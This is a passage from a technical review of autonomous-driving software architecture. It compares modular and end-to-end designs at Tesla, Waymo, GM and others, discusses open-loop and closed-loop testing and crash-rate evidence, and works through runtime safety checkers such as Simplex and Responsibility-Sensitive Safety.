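Later studies tested whether more accurate predictions lead to better driving. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the usual accuracy measures do not fully reflect driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues combined several prediction models with two planners in simulation and found that more accurate models did not always lead to better driving. Some smaller versions of the models, with up to 86% fewer parameters, led to driving that was as good as with the full versions or better.

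One reason is that prediction contests require a single forecast per scene, while a car needs a new one many times a second. If the forecasts alternate between the van staying in its lane and cutting in, the car may repeatedly brake and speed up, even if the forecasts are fairly accurate on average.

Minor, plausible detection errors can also make a learned planner drive unsafely. *EMPERROR* (2024) showed this by imitating the mistakes of three modern camera-based detectors, including duplicate objects, and feeding them to a planner trained on examples of driving.

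Better measures help predict how planners will perform when their errors can build up over a drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores from NAVSIM, which doesn't let errors build up, with results from a simulator that does. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Multiplying only the scores for collisions, drivable area and progress worked as well as the full formula. But the comparison covered only eight methods, and small deviations could still accumulate into failures that NAVSIM missed.

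### Contracts between modules

An interface contract states what a module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold. Cruise's collision detection system could have required a position accurate to half a metre, and the tracker would have had to report when it couldn't provide one. Without a reliable position, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

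Contracts work best for properties that engineers can state exactly, such as units, time stamps and the maximum age of a message. Wu and colleagues observe that learned models lack an explicit specification of what they do. A developer can measure how often a detector misses pedestrians in a test set, but can't guarantee the same rate on a new street at night. Somebody also has to think of an assumption before it can go into a contract, such as the assumption in Uber's software that pedestrians would use crosswalks.

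Wu and colleagues suggest limiting what can change at the interface between modules, for instance by calibrating a model's probabilities. If a calibrated detector assigns a 70% probability to each of a hundred labels, about 70 should be correct. Another module can then interpret 70% the same way after the detector is updated.

### Passing on uncertainty

A planner can use probabilities to prepare for more than one outcome. Bouzidi and colleagues tested a planner that keeps separate plans for different predictions but starts them all with the same movement. In the van example, the car might slow slightly now, which suits both possibilities, and decide whether to brake or continue once the van's movement is clearer.

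This takes more computing time, and it fails if the list of possibilities leaves out the right one. In Tempe, a precise probability for "vehicle" or "bicycle" would not have helped much when the system expected either one to travel along the lane. A planner that reacts strongly to every unlikely danger also brakes too often, which is why Uber suppressed emergency braking.

### Freedom from interference

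ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, uses the term "freedom from interference" to mean that a failure in one element can't spread to another and break a safety requirement. If the navigation software crashes, for example, it must not overwrite the brake controller's memory or use up the controller's processing time. Engineers can separate the memory, reserve processor time for critical tasks and check messages for delay or corruption.

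In the Volvo that crashed in Tempe, Volvo's own system had been switched off because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's. The radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between competing commands. Switching off Volvo's system removed the conflict but also a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority, so both systems could stay on.

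Even with freedom from interference, a module can send a wrong answer through the proper channel. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car, and the car's false report of a side impact caused harm without any message being corrupted. Koopman therefore argues that safety work must also cover functional insufficiencies, where a system works as its developers built it to, but not well enough for the situation.

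### Testing the whole car

An improvement to one module can cause problems in others, so developers also test the whole system for regressions before a release. They run it through a large set of recorded and simulated situations and compare the results with those of the previous version.

A software update can raise a car's average test score and still introduce serious errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that updates to commercial models tend to correct some cases and break others. A driving release that fixes 30 scenarios and breaks 10 would score better overall, even if all 10 involved children near parked cars.

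Testing perception by its effect on the planner can show which errors matter most. However, *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) acknowledges that the scores apply only to the planner used in the test. Perception therefore has to be tested again for each new planner.

Recorded traffic in a replay also can't respond to what the car does. If the new software brakes the car earlier than the old software did, a recorded car behind may run into it, even though a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated drivers can respond, but then the result depends on how realistic they are.

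Even extensive test driving can fail to reveal a rare combination of errors. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

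## Does end-to-end learning remove the modules, and does it drive better?

In Tempe and San Francisco, errors grew as they passed from one module to the next. Developers who use end-to-end learning hope to avoid this by training the whole driving system together, from sensor data to a trajectory or to steering and acceleration. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the main benefit as optimising perception and planning together.

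End-to-end driving goes back to at least 1989, when a small neural network called ALVINN learned to follow roads. According to Kapse, it took a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser image, passed them through 29 hidden units and chose how sharply to turn. NVIDIA trained a larger network to steer from camera images in 2016, but *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* notes that it could handle only fairly simple highway driving. The paper says the approach revived in the 2020s because developers can now train on millions of hours of driving from large fleets.

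### Separate modules, joint training and single networks

In a conventional modular car, each learned module has its own training target. The detector learns to match boxes people have drawn around objects, and the prediction network learns to match the paths that vehicles later took. Neither target measures how well the car drives.

UniAD, a research system from 2023, keeps recognisable modules but trains them together. The modules track objects, map the road, predict where other road users will go and which areas they will occupy, and plan the car's path. *PARA-Drive*, by Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, explains that UniAD's planner receives latent features from the earlier modules as well as their finished outputs. Latent features are long lists of numbers that a network learns to use without anyone assigning them a meaning. They can carry more information than a labelled box around an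 object. For example, a cyclist looking over one shoulder may affect the features even if nobody created a label for that behaviour.

PARA-Drive, built by Weng and colleagues, runs mapping, prediction and planning in parallel. The network first turns the sensor data into a bird's-eye view of the surroundings, stored as latent features, and all three modules work from this view. The planner therefore doesn't wait for the predicted paths or receive them. The other modules still help the planner during training, because their errors shape the features that they all share. During driving, the system can switch off these modules when their outputs aren't needed. It runs almost three times as fast as earlier designs.

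A developer can also leave out the labelled outputs and train one network from sensors to driving, as ALVINN's developers did. The safety researcher Philip Koopman uses "end-to-end" mainly for designs like this. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, he describes raw images going into one large piece of machine learning and driving decisions coming out. Weng and colleagues use the term more broadly and call UniAD "end-to-end yet modular". In their usage, "modular" describes how engineers divide a system and "end-to-end" describes how they train it, so one system can be both.

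### How a driving error changes perception

A small example shows what joint training does. Suppose a bus has stopped 20 metres ahead and the car's sensor gives a raw reading of 10. Perception multiplies the reading by a to estimate the distance, and the planner multiplies that estimate by b to decide how far to drive before stopping:

estimated distance = a × 10

distance driven = b × estimated distance

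At first a is 2 and b is 1. The perception module correctly estimates the distance to the bus as 20 metres, but the planner makes the car drive the full 20 metres, and it touches the bus. A human driver in the same situation stopped after 18 metres.

If the developers train the modules separately, perception does not change, because it already matches its target. The planner learns a value of 0.9 for b, and the car stops after 18 metres.

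Joint training starts from the final error, which is 2 metres, and works backwards to find how much each number contributed to it. Raising a by a small amount would add 10 times that amount to the distance driven, and raising b would add 20 times. The training then adjusts both numbers in proportion, here with a step size of 0.002:

a = 2 − 0.002 × 2 × 10 = 1.96

b = 1 − 0.002 × 2 × 20 = 0.92

The car now drives 0.92 × 19.6 = 18.03 metres, almost exactly as far as the human driver. But perception's "estimated distance" output, which was correct at 20 metres, is now 19.6.

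More driving data of the same kind wouldn't correct the label, because any a and b that multiply to 1.8 produce the same driving. If a were 3.6 and b were 0.5, the car would estimate the bus to be 36 metres away and still stop in the right place. Correcting perception alone would then make the car stop in the wrong place, as it would with separate modules tuned to each other's mistakes.

Developers can keep an output close to its label by adding a second penalty during training, in this case for any difference between the estimated and measured distance. UniAD and PARA-Drive both use such penalties. The penalties need labelled data, as separate training does, and developers have to decide how much weight to give a mismatch with the label relative to an error in the driving.

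Even an accurate label may not explain what the car does. PARA-Drive's planner works from the shared features, so the system could draw a box around a cyclist who had no effect on the planned trajectory. An engineer who finds the box in the log knows that the network detected the cyclist, but not why the car steered as it did. In a system whose planner receives only boxes, the engineer can delete the box, run the planner again and see whether the trajectory changes.

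### Tesla's argument against interfaces

Tesla switched to end-to-end learning in 2024. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, concedes the old modular system was much easier to debug. But he argues in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the interface between perception and planning is "very ill-defined" and can lose critical information. The planner should account for uncertainty in perception, but he considers it very hard to pass that uncertainty through a chain of modules.

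He also argues that developers can't write down what people want from a driver. One of his examples is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or briefly use the oncoming lane, and most people would go round if they could see that the lane was empty. A planner that scores its options with a formula needs one penalty for the puddle and another for the oncoming lane, and the right penalties depend on how deep the water is and how far ahead the car can see. A network trained on human driving can learn the trade-off from examples.

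In Elluswamy's most impressive example, a car on a highway spins, hits a barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla begins braking at about 4 m/s² while the other car is still moving out of its way. A planner that assumed the other car would keep going in the same direction would not yet have braked for it. But the company selected this clip, so it doesn't show how often the network gets such cases right. A separate prediction module trained on enough crashes might also learn the same reaction.

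An end-to-end network takes in so much data that it can easily learn a false connection, for instance that shaking branches are a reason to brake. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy estimates that half a minute of video from seven cameras, with the other inputs, comes to about two billion tokens, the small units of data that the network processes. The network has to reduce them to two, the next steering and acceleration commands.

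Learning from people does not remove the need to write down preferences either. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes a common two-phase training process. The network first imitates good human drivers, then improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as larger safety margins and smoother driving. Somebody has to choose and weight those rewards, much as a planning team chooses the weights in a cost formula. The paper lists reward design among the method's challenges.

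### What Tesla still takes from a map

With version 14, in October 2025, Tesla moved part of the route planner's job into the driving network. According to the release notes in Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year*, Tesla added navigation and routing to the network so that it could handle blocked roads and detours in real time. The network still had a route to follow, since the same notes describe the car choosing forks "to follow your navigation route". In June 2026, Elluswamy listed maps and navigation among the network's inputs and showed it recognising that cones had closed a road and that it needed a different navigation route.

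Version 15 began reaching early-access customers on 21 November 2026. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, its navigation learns from the routes other Teslas take, but for now only at the start and end of a trip. Tesla plans to extend this to the whole route. For most of a journey, then, the network probably still follows a route from navigation software. Tesla doesn't use HD maps, so a map outside the network supplies roads and directions, while the network works out the lanes from its cameras.

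It makes sense to keep some of this boundary because a car needs a map and reports from other vehicles to compare roads that are out of sight. In the four-junction example, a car at B can see cones across the road to D and turn away without waiting for a traffic service to report the closure. But its cameras can't show whether there is a queue between C and D, and more training won't change that.

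### Waymo, GM and Wayve

Waymo agrees with part of Tesla's criticism. In its August 2026 list of lessons, Waymo says developers once used one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green. It calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. The company now uses fewer, larger models, which can learn from more data, and uses them to train smaller models that run on the car's computer.

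But Waymo rejects a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because engineers would find it hard to understand the network's decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026), so Waymo uses a separate layer to check each proposed trajectory.

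Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes how the larger models fit together. The components exchange latent features, and during training a driving error can adjust all of them, as in the bus example. The model also produces objects, their attributes and a graph of the road in a form that people and other software can read. By Weng and colleagues' definition, this system is both end-to-end and modular. Yoshida calls it a mystery how Waymo can combine the two kinds of learning. UniAD shows that the combination is possible, but because it is a research system, it provides little evidence of how well the combination works in a taxi fleet.

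General Motors calls its version of the compromise "compound AI". *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a shared network that first combines data from different sensors. Perception decoders turn the result into readable outputs such as tracked objects and a map. The trajectory generator receives these outputs along with the latent features, and guardrails then test the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. GM plans to use this one system for all its products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, changing which capabilities each one includes.

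Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, expects the readable outputs to let engineers test components separately and trace failures more easily. That should help when an object is missing from the perception output. It will help less when the object is there but the trajectory doesn't account for it, because the generator also receives latent features and may have relied on those. Agarwal makes a reasonable case for the design but reports no driving results.

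Wayve, a British company, trains a single model for the entire driving task and argues that this makes it easier to adapt to new cities, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The company has long promoted driving with ordinary navigation directions instead of HD maps.

The table shows which of the old boundaries each design keeps. A dash marks a boundary that GM's and Wayve's general descriptions leave open.

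| System | Route | Map | Trajectory | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA-Drive | Arrives as a command such as "keep forward" | The network draws its own | A separate output | Not part of the research |
| Tesla | Comes from navigation, but the network can respond to a blocked road | Ordinary navigation map, no HD map | Not needed as an interface, though the car displays its planned path | The network produces steering and acceleration |
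| Waymo | Waymo decides where its cars may go | HD map, as one input among several | A separate output, which another layer can reject | Follows the accepted trajectory |
| GM | – | Perception produces one | A separate output, which guardrails test | – |
| Wayve | Directions from navigation | No HD map | Part of one model's task | – |

Joint training has mostly changed the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning, where developers had the most trouble specifying what one module should pass to the next. Even Tesla still uses a route in some form, and companies that want to check the trajectory before the car acts on it still have their systems output one.

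### Testing against recordings

The easiest way to compare these designs is an open-loop test. The system receives sensor data recorded on a human driver's trip and plans a path, and the test measures how far that path is from the one the driver took. The plan never moves the car, so at the next moment the system again receives what the sensors recorded from the human driver's position.

In a closed-loop test, the system drives a real or simulated car, so its decisions affect the situations it faces next. If a planner makes a new plan every half second and always aims 5 centimetres too far to the right, its error stays at 5 centimetres in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the error accumulates if nothing corrects it. After seven and a half seconds the car has drifted 75 centimetres, which is enough to move a 2-metre-wide car from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane to its edge.

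Weng and colleagues tested PARA-Drive in an open loop on nuScenes, a collection of short recordings of real driving. Compared with earlier systems, it reduced position errors by up to 28.8% and collision rates by up to 43.3%, counting a collision whenever the planned path ran into a recorded road user. They also tested many arrangements of the modules within one framework, which makes their comparison fairer than most. Chains of modules, parallel modules and mixtures of the two could all perform about as well as the best existing systems. This suggests that, at least on recordings, the arrangement matters less than advocates of particular arrangements tend to think.

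The most useful finding by Weng and colleagues may be that the earlier scores were unreliable. UniAD's developers had reported a collision rate of 0.31%, and those of VAD, another jointly trained system, 0.21%, but the two teams had calculated the rate differently. One had left out pedestrians, for example, and the other had averaged over shorter times. When Weng's team used the same method for both, UniAD had the lower rate, at 0.17% against 0.27%.

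The usual scoring software even found collisions in 0.38% of cases when it scored the human drivers' own paths. It ignored the direction the car was facing and divided the road into half-metre squares, so a car turning near a parked vehicle could appear to hit it. Weng and colleagues fixed both problems and put pedestrians back into the test. They then compared UniAD and VAD with AD-MLP, a simple network with no perception at all:

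| System | Position error, all scenes | Collision rate, all scenes | Position error, turns and lane changes | Collision rate, turns and lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.83 m | 0.40% | 0.99 m | 0.15% |
| VAD | 0.78 m | 0.30% | 1.08 m | 0.34% |
| AD-MLP | 0.56 m | 0.20% | 0.94 m | 0.94% |

AD-MLP, which had no view of the road, had the best scores over all the scenes. Most of the recordings show a car driving straight, so a network can score well by predicting that the car will continue its current motion. In turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's collision rate was six times UniAD's, but its position error was still the smallest. A developer who looked only at position error would have chosen AD-MLP both overall and for turns and lane changes.

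The researchers also found that a system without a mapping module could plan paths off the lane or the road while its position error and collision rate stayed the same, so these usual scores did not reflect the need for the module.

### Closed-loop results

The results of the two kinds of test conflicted most clearly in 2023, when Daniel Dauner and colleagues tried several planners on the nuPlan benchmark. One of their own planners, which used no learning, generated 15 candidate trajectories from the lane's centre line by varying the speed and sideways offset, simulated each briefly and chose the one with the best score. It scored about 93 out of 100 in closed-loop tests, well ahead of the learned planners of the time, but only 42 in open-loop tests. A simple network that they trained to match human paths scored 86 in open-loop tests and little more than 50 in closed-loop ones.

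This result was a useful warning about open-loop scores, but it didn't show that modular cars drive better than end-to-end ones. nuPlan gave every planner the positions of nearby vehicles, so none of them had to work from camera images. The rule-based planner also chose its trajectories using measures much like the benchmark's own. In 2024, according to its developers, a learned planner called PLUTO became the first to beat the rule-based planner in nuPlan's closed-loop tests.

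Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark on 220 short simulated routes, tests whole systems from sensors to driving. Its score reflects how much of each route the car completes, with deductions for collisions and traffic violations. In the original 2024 results, AD-MLP scored 18 out of 100 and UniAD 46. By the end of 2025, a learned system called TransFuser v6 had reached 95. End-to-end systems can therefore drive well in closed-loop simulation, and this benchmark leaves little room to show further progress. However, TransFuser v6 learned from an expert program in the same simulator, where streets and road users are more predictable than real ones.

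Tesla and Waymo agree that open-loop tests, which replay recorded data, aren't enough. Tesla's Elluswamy warns that a network may look amazing in these tests and still not drive well. Both companies therefore simulate how the scene would change in response to the car.

Tesla does this with a second neural network, which generates the views from all eight cameras after each action. An older version of FSD once passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the human driver intervened. Tesla ran a newer version in the simulator from the same starting point, and it gave the person more room. Tesla can also take an ordinary highway recording and add a car that suddenly cuts in. But Elluswamy says the simulator and the driving network can train on the same data. If that data contains no overturned lorries, the driving network may handle one badly and the simulator may never produce a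 realistic one.

Kapse's October 2026 comparison of end-to-end and modular designs doesn't settle the matter either, because it reviews existing literature and contains no driving tests. Kapse proposes twelve yes-or-no questions about safety, surroundings, data and deployment to help developers choose a design. For seven of ten existing systems, the answers matched the design the developers had used, though some matches were only partial. The questions therefore roughly describe past choices, but the comparison doesn't show that those choices led to better driving. The ten systems also date from 1989 to 2023, before the current versions from Tesla and Waymo.

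### What the road records can show

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* states that by 2024 or 2025 end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular systems in driving and passenger comfort. Tesla has the most mileage to support such a claim. Elluswamy says that over 10 billion miles, driving with FSD was twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on.

In nearly all of those miles, a driver was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The figure measures the network and the driver together, so a network that made frequent mistakes could still have a good record if drivers caught them. Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If they turn it off in heavy snow, more of the dangerous miles will be counted as manual.

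Tesla also says that version 15 cut the rate of critical interventions, in which a driver has to step in, by a factor of 25. Nedelea points out that the company didn't give the starting figure. According to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, Electrek estimated that the new version would go about 50,000 miles between such interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the previous version. Both numbers may be fair guesses, but many interventions prevent nothing worse than a missed turn or a scraped wheel, so they can't be used to measure crash rates.

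Driverless miles are better evidence, and Waymo has far more of them. It has driven over 200 million miles without a human driver. According to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Tesla's unsupervised taxis had driven about 380,000 miles in six cities by July 2026. That is about one five-hundredth of Waymo's total.

On American roads, police record a crash roughly once every 500,000 miles, and somebody dies roughly once every 80 million. At those rates, human drivers would have about 400 recorded crashes and two or three deaths over Waymo's distance. Over Tesla's 380,000 miles, they would probably have one recorded crash or none. Even if Tesla's taxis had driven that distance without a crash, their true rate could still be as high as one crash every 127,000 miles (at 95% confidence, using the common rule of thumb of three divided by the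 distance). That is about four times the human rate, so a crash-free record would not show whether the taxis were safer or more dangerous than people.

Waymo's record is long enough to compare with human driving. In 2025, Waymo researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence that Waymo's service was safer than human driving where it operated, although an independent study would be more convincing.

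Comparing Waymo with Tesla gives only weak evidence about architecture. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's have only cameras. If a Waymo brakes for a pedestrian in the dark and a Tesla doesn't, the lidar may explain the difference better than how the network was divided. The companies also work in different cities and weather, and Waymo prepares an HD map before it opens a new area. Waymo also can't serve as the modular side of the comparison, because it trains its components end to end.

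Tesla's long supervised record can't make up for its short driverless one. Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it is fully autonomous is a "false summit", because a system can get the experience it needs only by driving without a person in the car (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is right that a car with an attentive driver rarely has to handle a difficult situation without help.

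A fair test would give two groups of cars the same sensors, training data and streets, and vary only how the software is divided and trained. Weng and colleagues came close to this, but they tested on recordings. A company that already runs a large fleet could run this test on the road, and would learn more from it than from another comparison with a rival.

### Which design is more common?

Two papers seem to contradict each other about how the automated driving systems now on the road are designed. In January 2026, Ullrich and colleagues described current systems as predominantly modular, with AI increasingly used inside the modules. In March, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* described end-to-end learning as "becoming a dominant commercial strategy".

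The papers mostly cover different cars. Ullrich and colleagues write about highly automated and driverless vehicles, and they count a car as modular even if every module runs a neural network. The March paper focuses on consumer cars that drive themselves under a human driver's supervision. In June 2026, Elluswamy put the number of vehicles with Tesla's self-driving software at 1.3 million, so end-to-end learning is ahead by number of cars. Most of those cars don't have an ADS as J3016 defines it, because the driver still has to supervise.

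Waymo would lead in a count of driverless miles, but those miles could be used to support either paper. Waymo's components learn together from driving errors, as the March paper's definition of end-to-end learning requires, but they also produce the labelled objects and road graph that engineers expect from a modular car.

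## Can a separate checker keep a learned driver within limits?

Engineers can test a trajectory before the car follows it, even if they can't explain why a neural network produced it. A runtime checker is a separate component that does this while the car is driving. It accepts each proposed trajectory, rejects it or substitutes something safer, usually a stop. If the network proposes a trajectory that goes round the bus into the path of an oncoming van, the checker only has to establish that the trajectory comes too close to the van, not find a better way past the bus.

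### The Simplex architecture

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed for control systems. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct, but not a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if they allow it only to rearrange the items and then check that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program has bugs.

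Simplex tests where a steering command would take the system. If a simple, reliable controller could still recover from there, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. A test like this cannot show that the command is correct, because several commands may be reasonable.

The recovery region is the set of states from which the backup controller can always recover. The checker has to switch to the backup at the edge of this region, well before the car is in danger. Foo points out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on an earlier paper by Sha, that a car can't avoid a wall by braking just before it hits. At 10 metres a second, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop. If the checker runs ten times a second, the car can travel another metre between checks, so the checker has to intervene at least 13.5 metres from the wall.

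Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions, while a second controller uses the 747's older, simpler control laws. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second one can handle.

A planner must search through many possible manoeuvres, while a checker only has to judge the one proposed. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) calls this the gap between finding and checking. A smaller program is also easier to verify. The paper cites an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that needed some 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. Even if proofs took less work, engineers would still need an exact statement to prove. Nobody can write down what a driving network should do in every scene, but a rule such as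 a minimum following distance is much easier to state.

### Calculating a safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye proposed a set of such statements, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. They wanted an alternative to test mileage because they estimated that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its decisions cause a death no more than once in a billion hours of driving. The car would have to repeat those miles after any change to the planning software.

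Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car starts at speed v and accelerates at a for the response time ρ, so it travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. A car that brakes at a constant rate travels its speed squared, divided by twice that rate, before it stops. If the rear car brakes at b and the front car, starting at speed w, brakes at B, the gap has to be at least

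d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B

It is enough to compare where the two cars stop. RSS assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so the gap is smallest either at the beginning or once both cars have stopped. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

Now let both cars drive at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car accelerates by up to 2 m/s². It can count on braking at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s²:

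d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

This is a gap of about two seconds. If the rear car can be sure of braking at 6 m/s², the distance falls to 22 metres. If worn tyres reduce its braking to 3 m/s², the distance rises to almost 59 metres. The formula is easy to verify, but a checker with the wrong figure for grip can enforce a distance that is far too short.

The safe distance also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If it could stop instantly, the rear car would have to stay 65.4 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed, but assuming very hard braking would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They therefore want regulators to help set such values.

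When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b once the response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that always does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. The proof is by induction. Before any collision there must be a moment when the gap first becomes too short, and following the rule from that moment prevents the collision. The same argument then applies to the next such moment.

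The car can do the calculation separately for each nearby vehicle and obey the strictest limit. Two cars driving towards each other need enough room for both stopping distances combined, which is about 131 metres at the same speeds if both brake at 4 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal safety theorems for both cases.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo says a separate layer checks its cars' trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one would break a limit or risk a collision. In this description, Waymo does not specify whether the car then takes another trajectory, brakes in its lane or pulls over.

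The layer is more complex than the checkers Sha had in mind. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. That may help it judge an unusual junction, where a distance formula is little help. But engineers can't prove that a learned model will interpret a junction correctly in the way they can prove that software enforces a speed limit.

The checker may also rely on the same model as the driver. In Waymo's 2025 account, the foundation model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the validation layer may have no record of that pedestrian either.

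### NVIDIA's parallel stacks

The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two NVIDIA driving systems in parallel. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end stack does the main driving and a classical safety stack adds redundancy and guardrails. Because the classical stack has its own perception and planning, it can offer another path, whereas a pure checker could only reject the one it was given.

Accounts differ on what happens when the end-to-end model and the classical stack disagree. heise's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* reports that the end-to-end model proposes what to do and the classical stack checks it. In RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Sarah Tariq, who runs NVIDIA's driving software, said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. TechDefused and Stellar Moments, reporting on NVIDIA's January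 2026 presentation, describe an evaluator that decides which stack is in control. Stellar Moments adds that the classical stack takes over when confidence is low.

The accounts may all be partly right. Ali Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive, told Turing Post that the classical stack provides redundancy, verification and explicit guardrails. But the difference matters for safety, because a checker that tests the trajectory itself can catch a mistake even when the network's confidence is high, while a switch that relies on confidence may let it through.

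The classical stack is also a complete driving system that took more than five years to build, so it is hardly a simple backup. Sha's reliability model, which Foo summarises, suggests that a second driver helps mainly if there is a good way to choose between the two. In a simple version of the model, a program works with probability e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort put into it. With C = 1 and E = 10, one program works 90% of the time. If three teams split that effort equally and their programs vote, the figure falls to 83%, because each program is less reliable. If a perfect test instead picks out any program that got the right answer, the figure rises to 98%. NVIDIA's evaluator may therefore matter as much as its second stack, although no test of driving is perfect and the model assumes that the programs fail independently.

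In the CLA, the human driver is the last check. It is a Level 2 car, so a person has to supervise it, and Kani told Quartz that the car's message to its driver is in effect "you cannot trust me". RoboHorizon reports that both stacks run on one chip, so a fault in that chip could stop both. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) warns that response times become less predictable when several neural networks share an accelerator. Kani says a car that drives without supervision will need more computing power and redundant sensors, including lidar.

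### Shared blind spots

The 40-metre rule helps only if the car has detected the vehicle in front. If perception misses that vehicle, a checker that relies on the same perception has no distance to calculate and approves the trajectory. The checker also needs accurate predictions of how detected objects will move. In Tempe, a checker that used Uber's mistaken predictions could have approved the path the car took.

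Jackson and colleagues see this as the main problem with using Simplex in cars. Simplex is based on the assumption that control is the hardest part to get right, but in a car, perception is more complicated and more prone to error. *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) similarly argues that a checker might make planning safe but that validating learned perception will be harder.

Jackson and colleagues concluded that giving the checker its own, simpler perception would not work. They want a checker to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, and they argue that one with simpler perception can't do all three. Suppose the checker brakes when more than 10% of lidar readings come from nearby. It will miss a motorcycle that accounts for only 5% of them. Lowering the threshold to 3% would let it detect the motorcycle,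 but it might then also brake for snowflakes on an empty road. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

They propose that the driving software should instead send lidar readings, digitally signed by the sensor, as evidence with each trajectory. A reading from 50 metres away shows that nothing blocked the beam up to that point. If enough readings cover the path ahead, no object above a certain size can be in it. The driving software can use a neural network to find beams that passed between snowflakes, while the checker only has to confirm the signatures, distances and spacing.

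Jackson and colleagues tried this on a race car and formally verified the lidar check. The check is the most convincing answer to the problem of shared perception, but only for objects already in the car's path. It would not react to a child about to run out from the pavement until the child was in the path, when it would be too late.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. If each has a dangerous miss once in 32,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers could then test each subsystem over tens of thousands of hours instead of testing the pair over a billion.

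The calculation depends heavily on the two subsystems failing independently. If 1% of one subsystem's misses coincide with the other's, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, they will fail together once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often. Using different sensors helps, since radar can work in fog that obscures a camera's view. Two networks that use the same cameras, or were trained on the same data, are more likely to miss the same things. Foo notes that there is no method to ensure that different versions of a program fail independently.

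### Needless interventions

A false alarm can cause a crash. Suppose a checker misclassifies a plastic bag as a solid object and brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 metres a second. The car stops within 25 metres. A driver 20 metres behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, needs 55 metres to stop but has only 45, and hits the car. If the checker had braked at 4 m/s², the driver would have had 70 metres and could have stopped in time.

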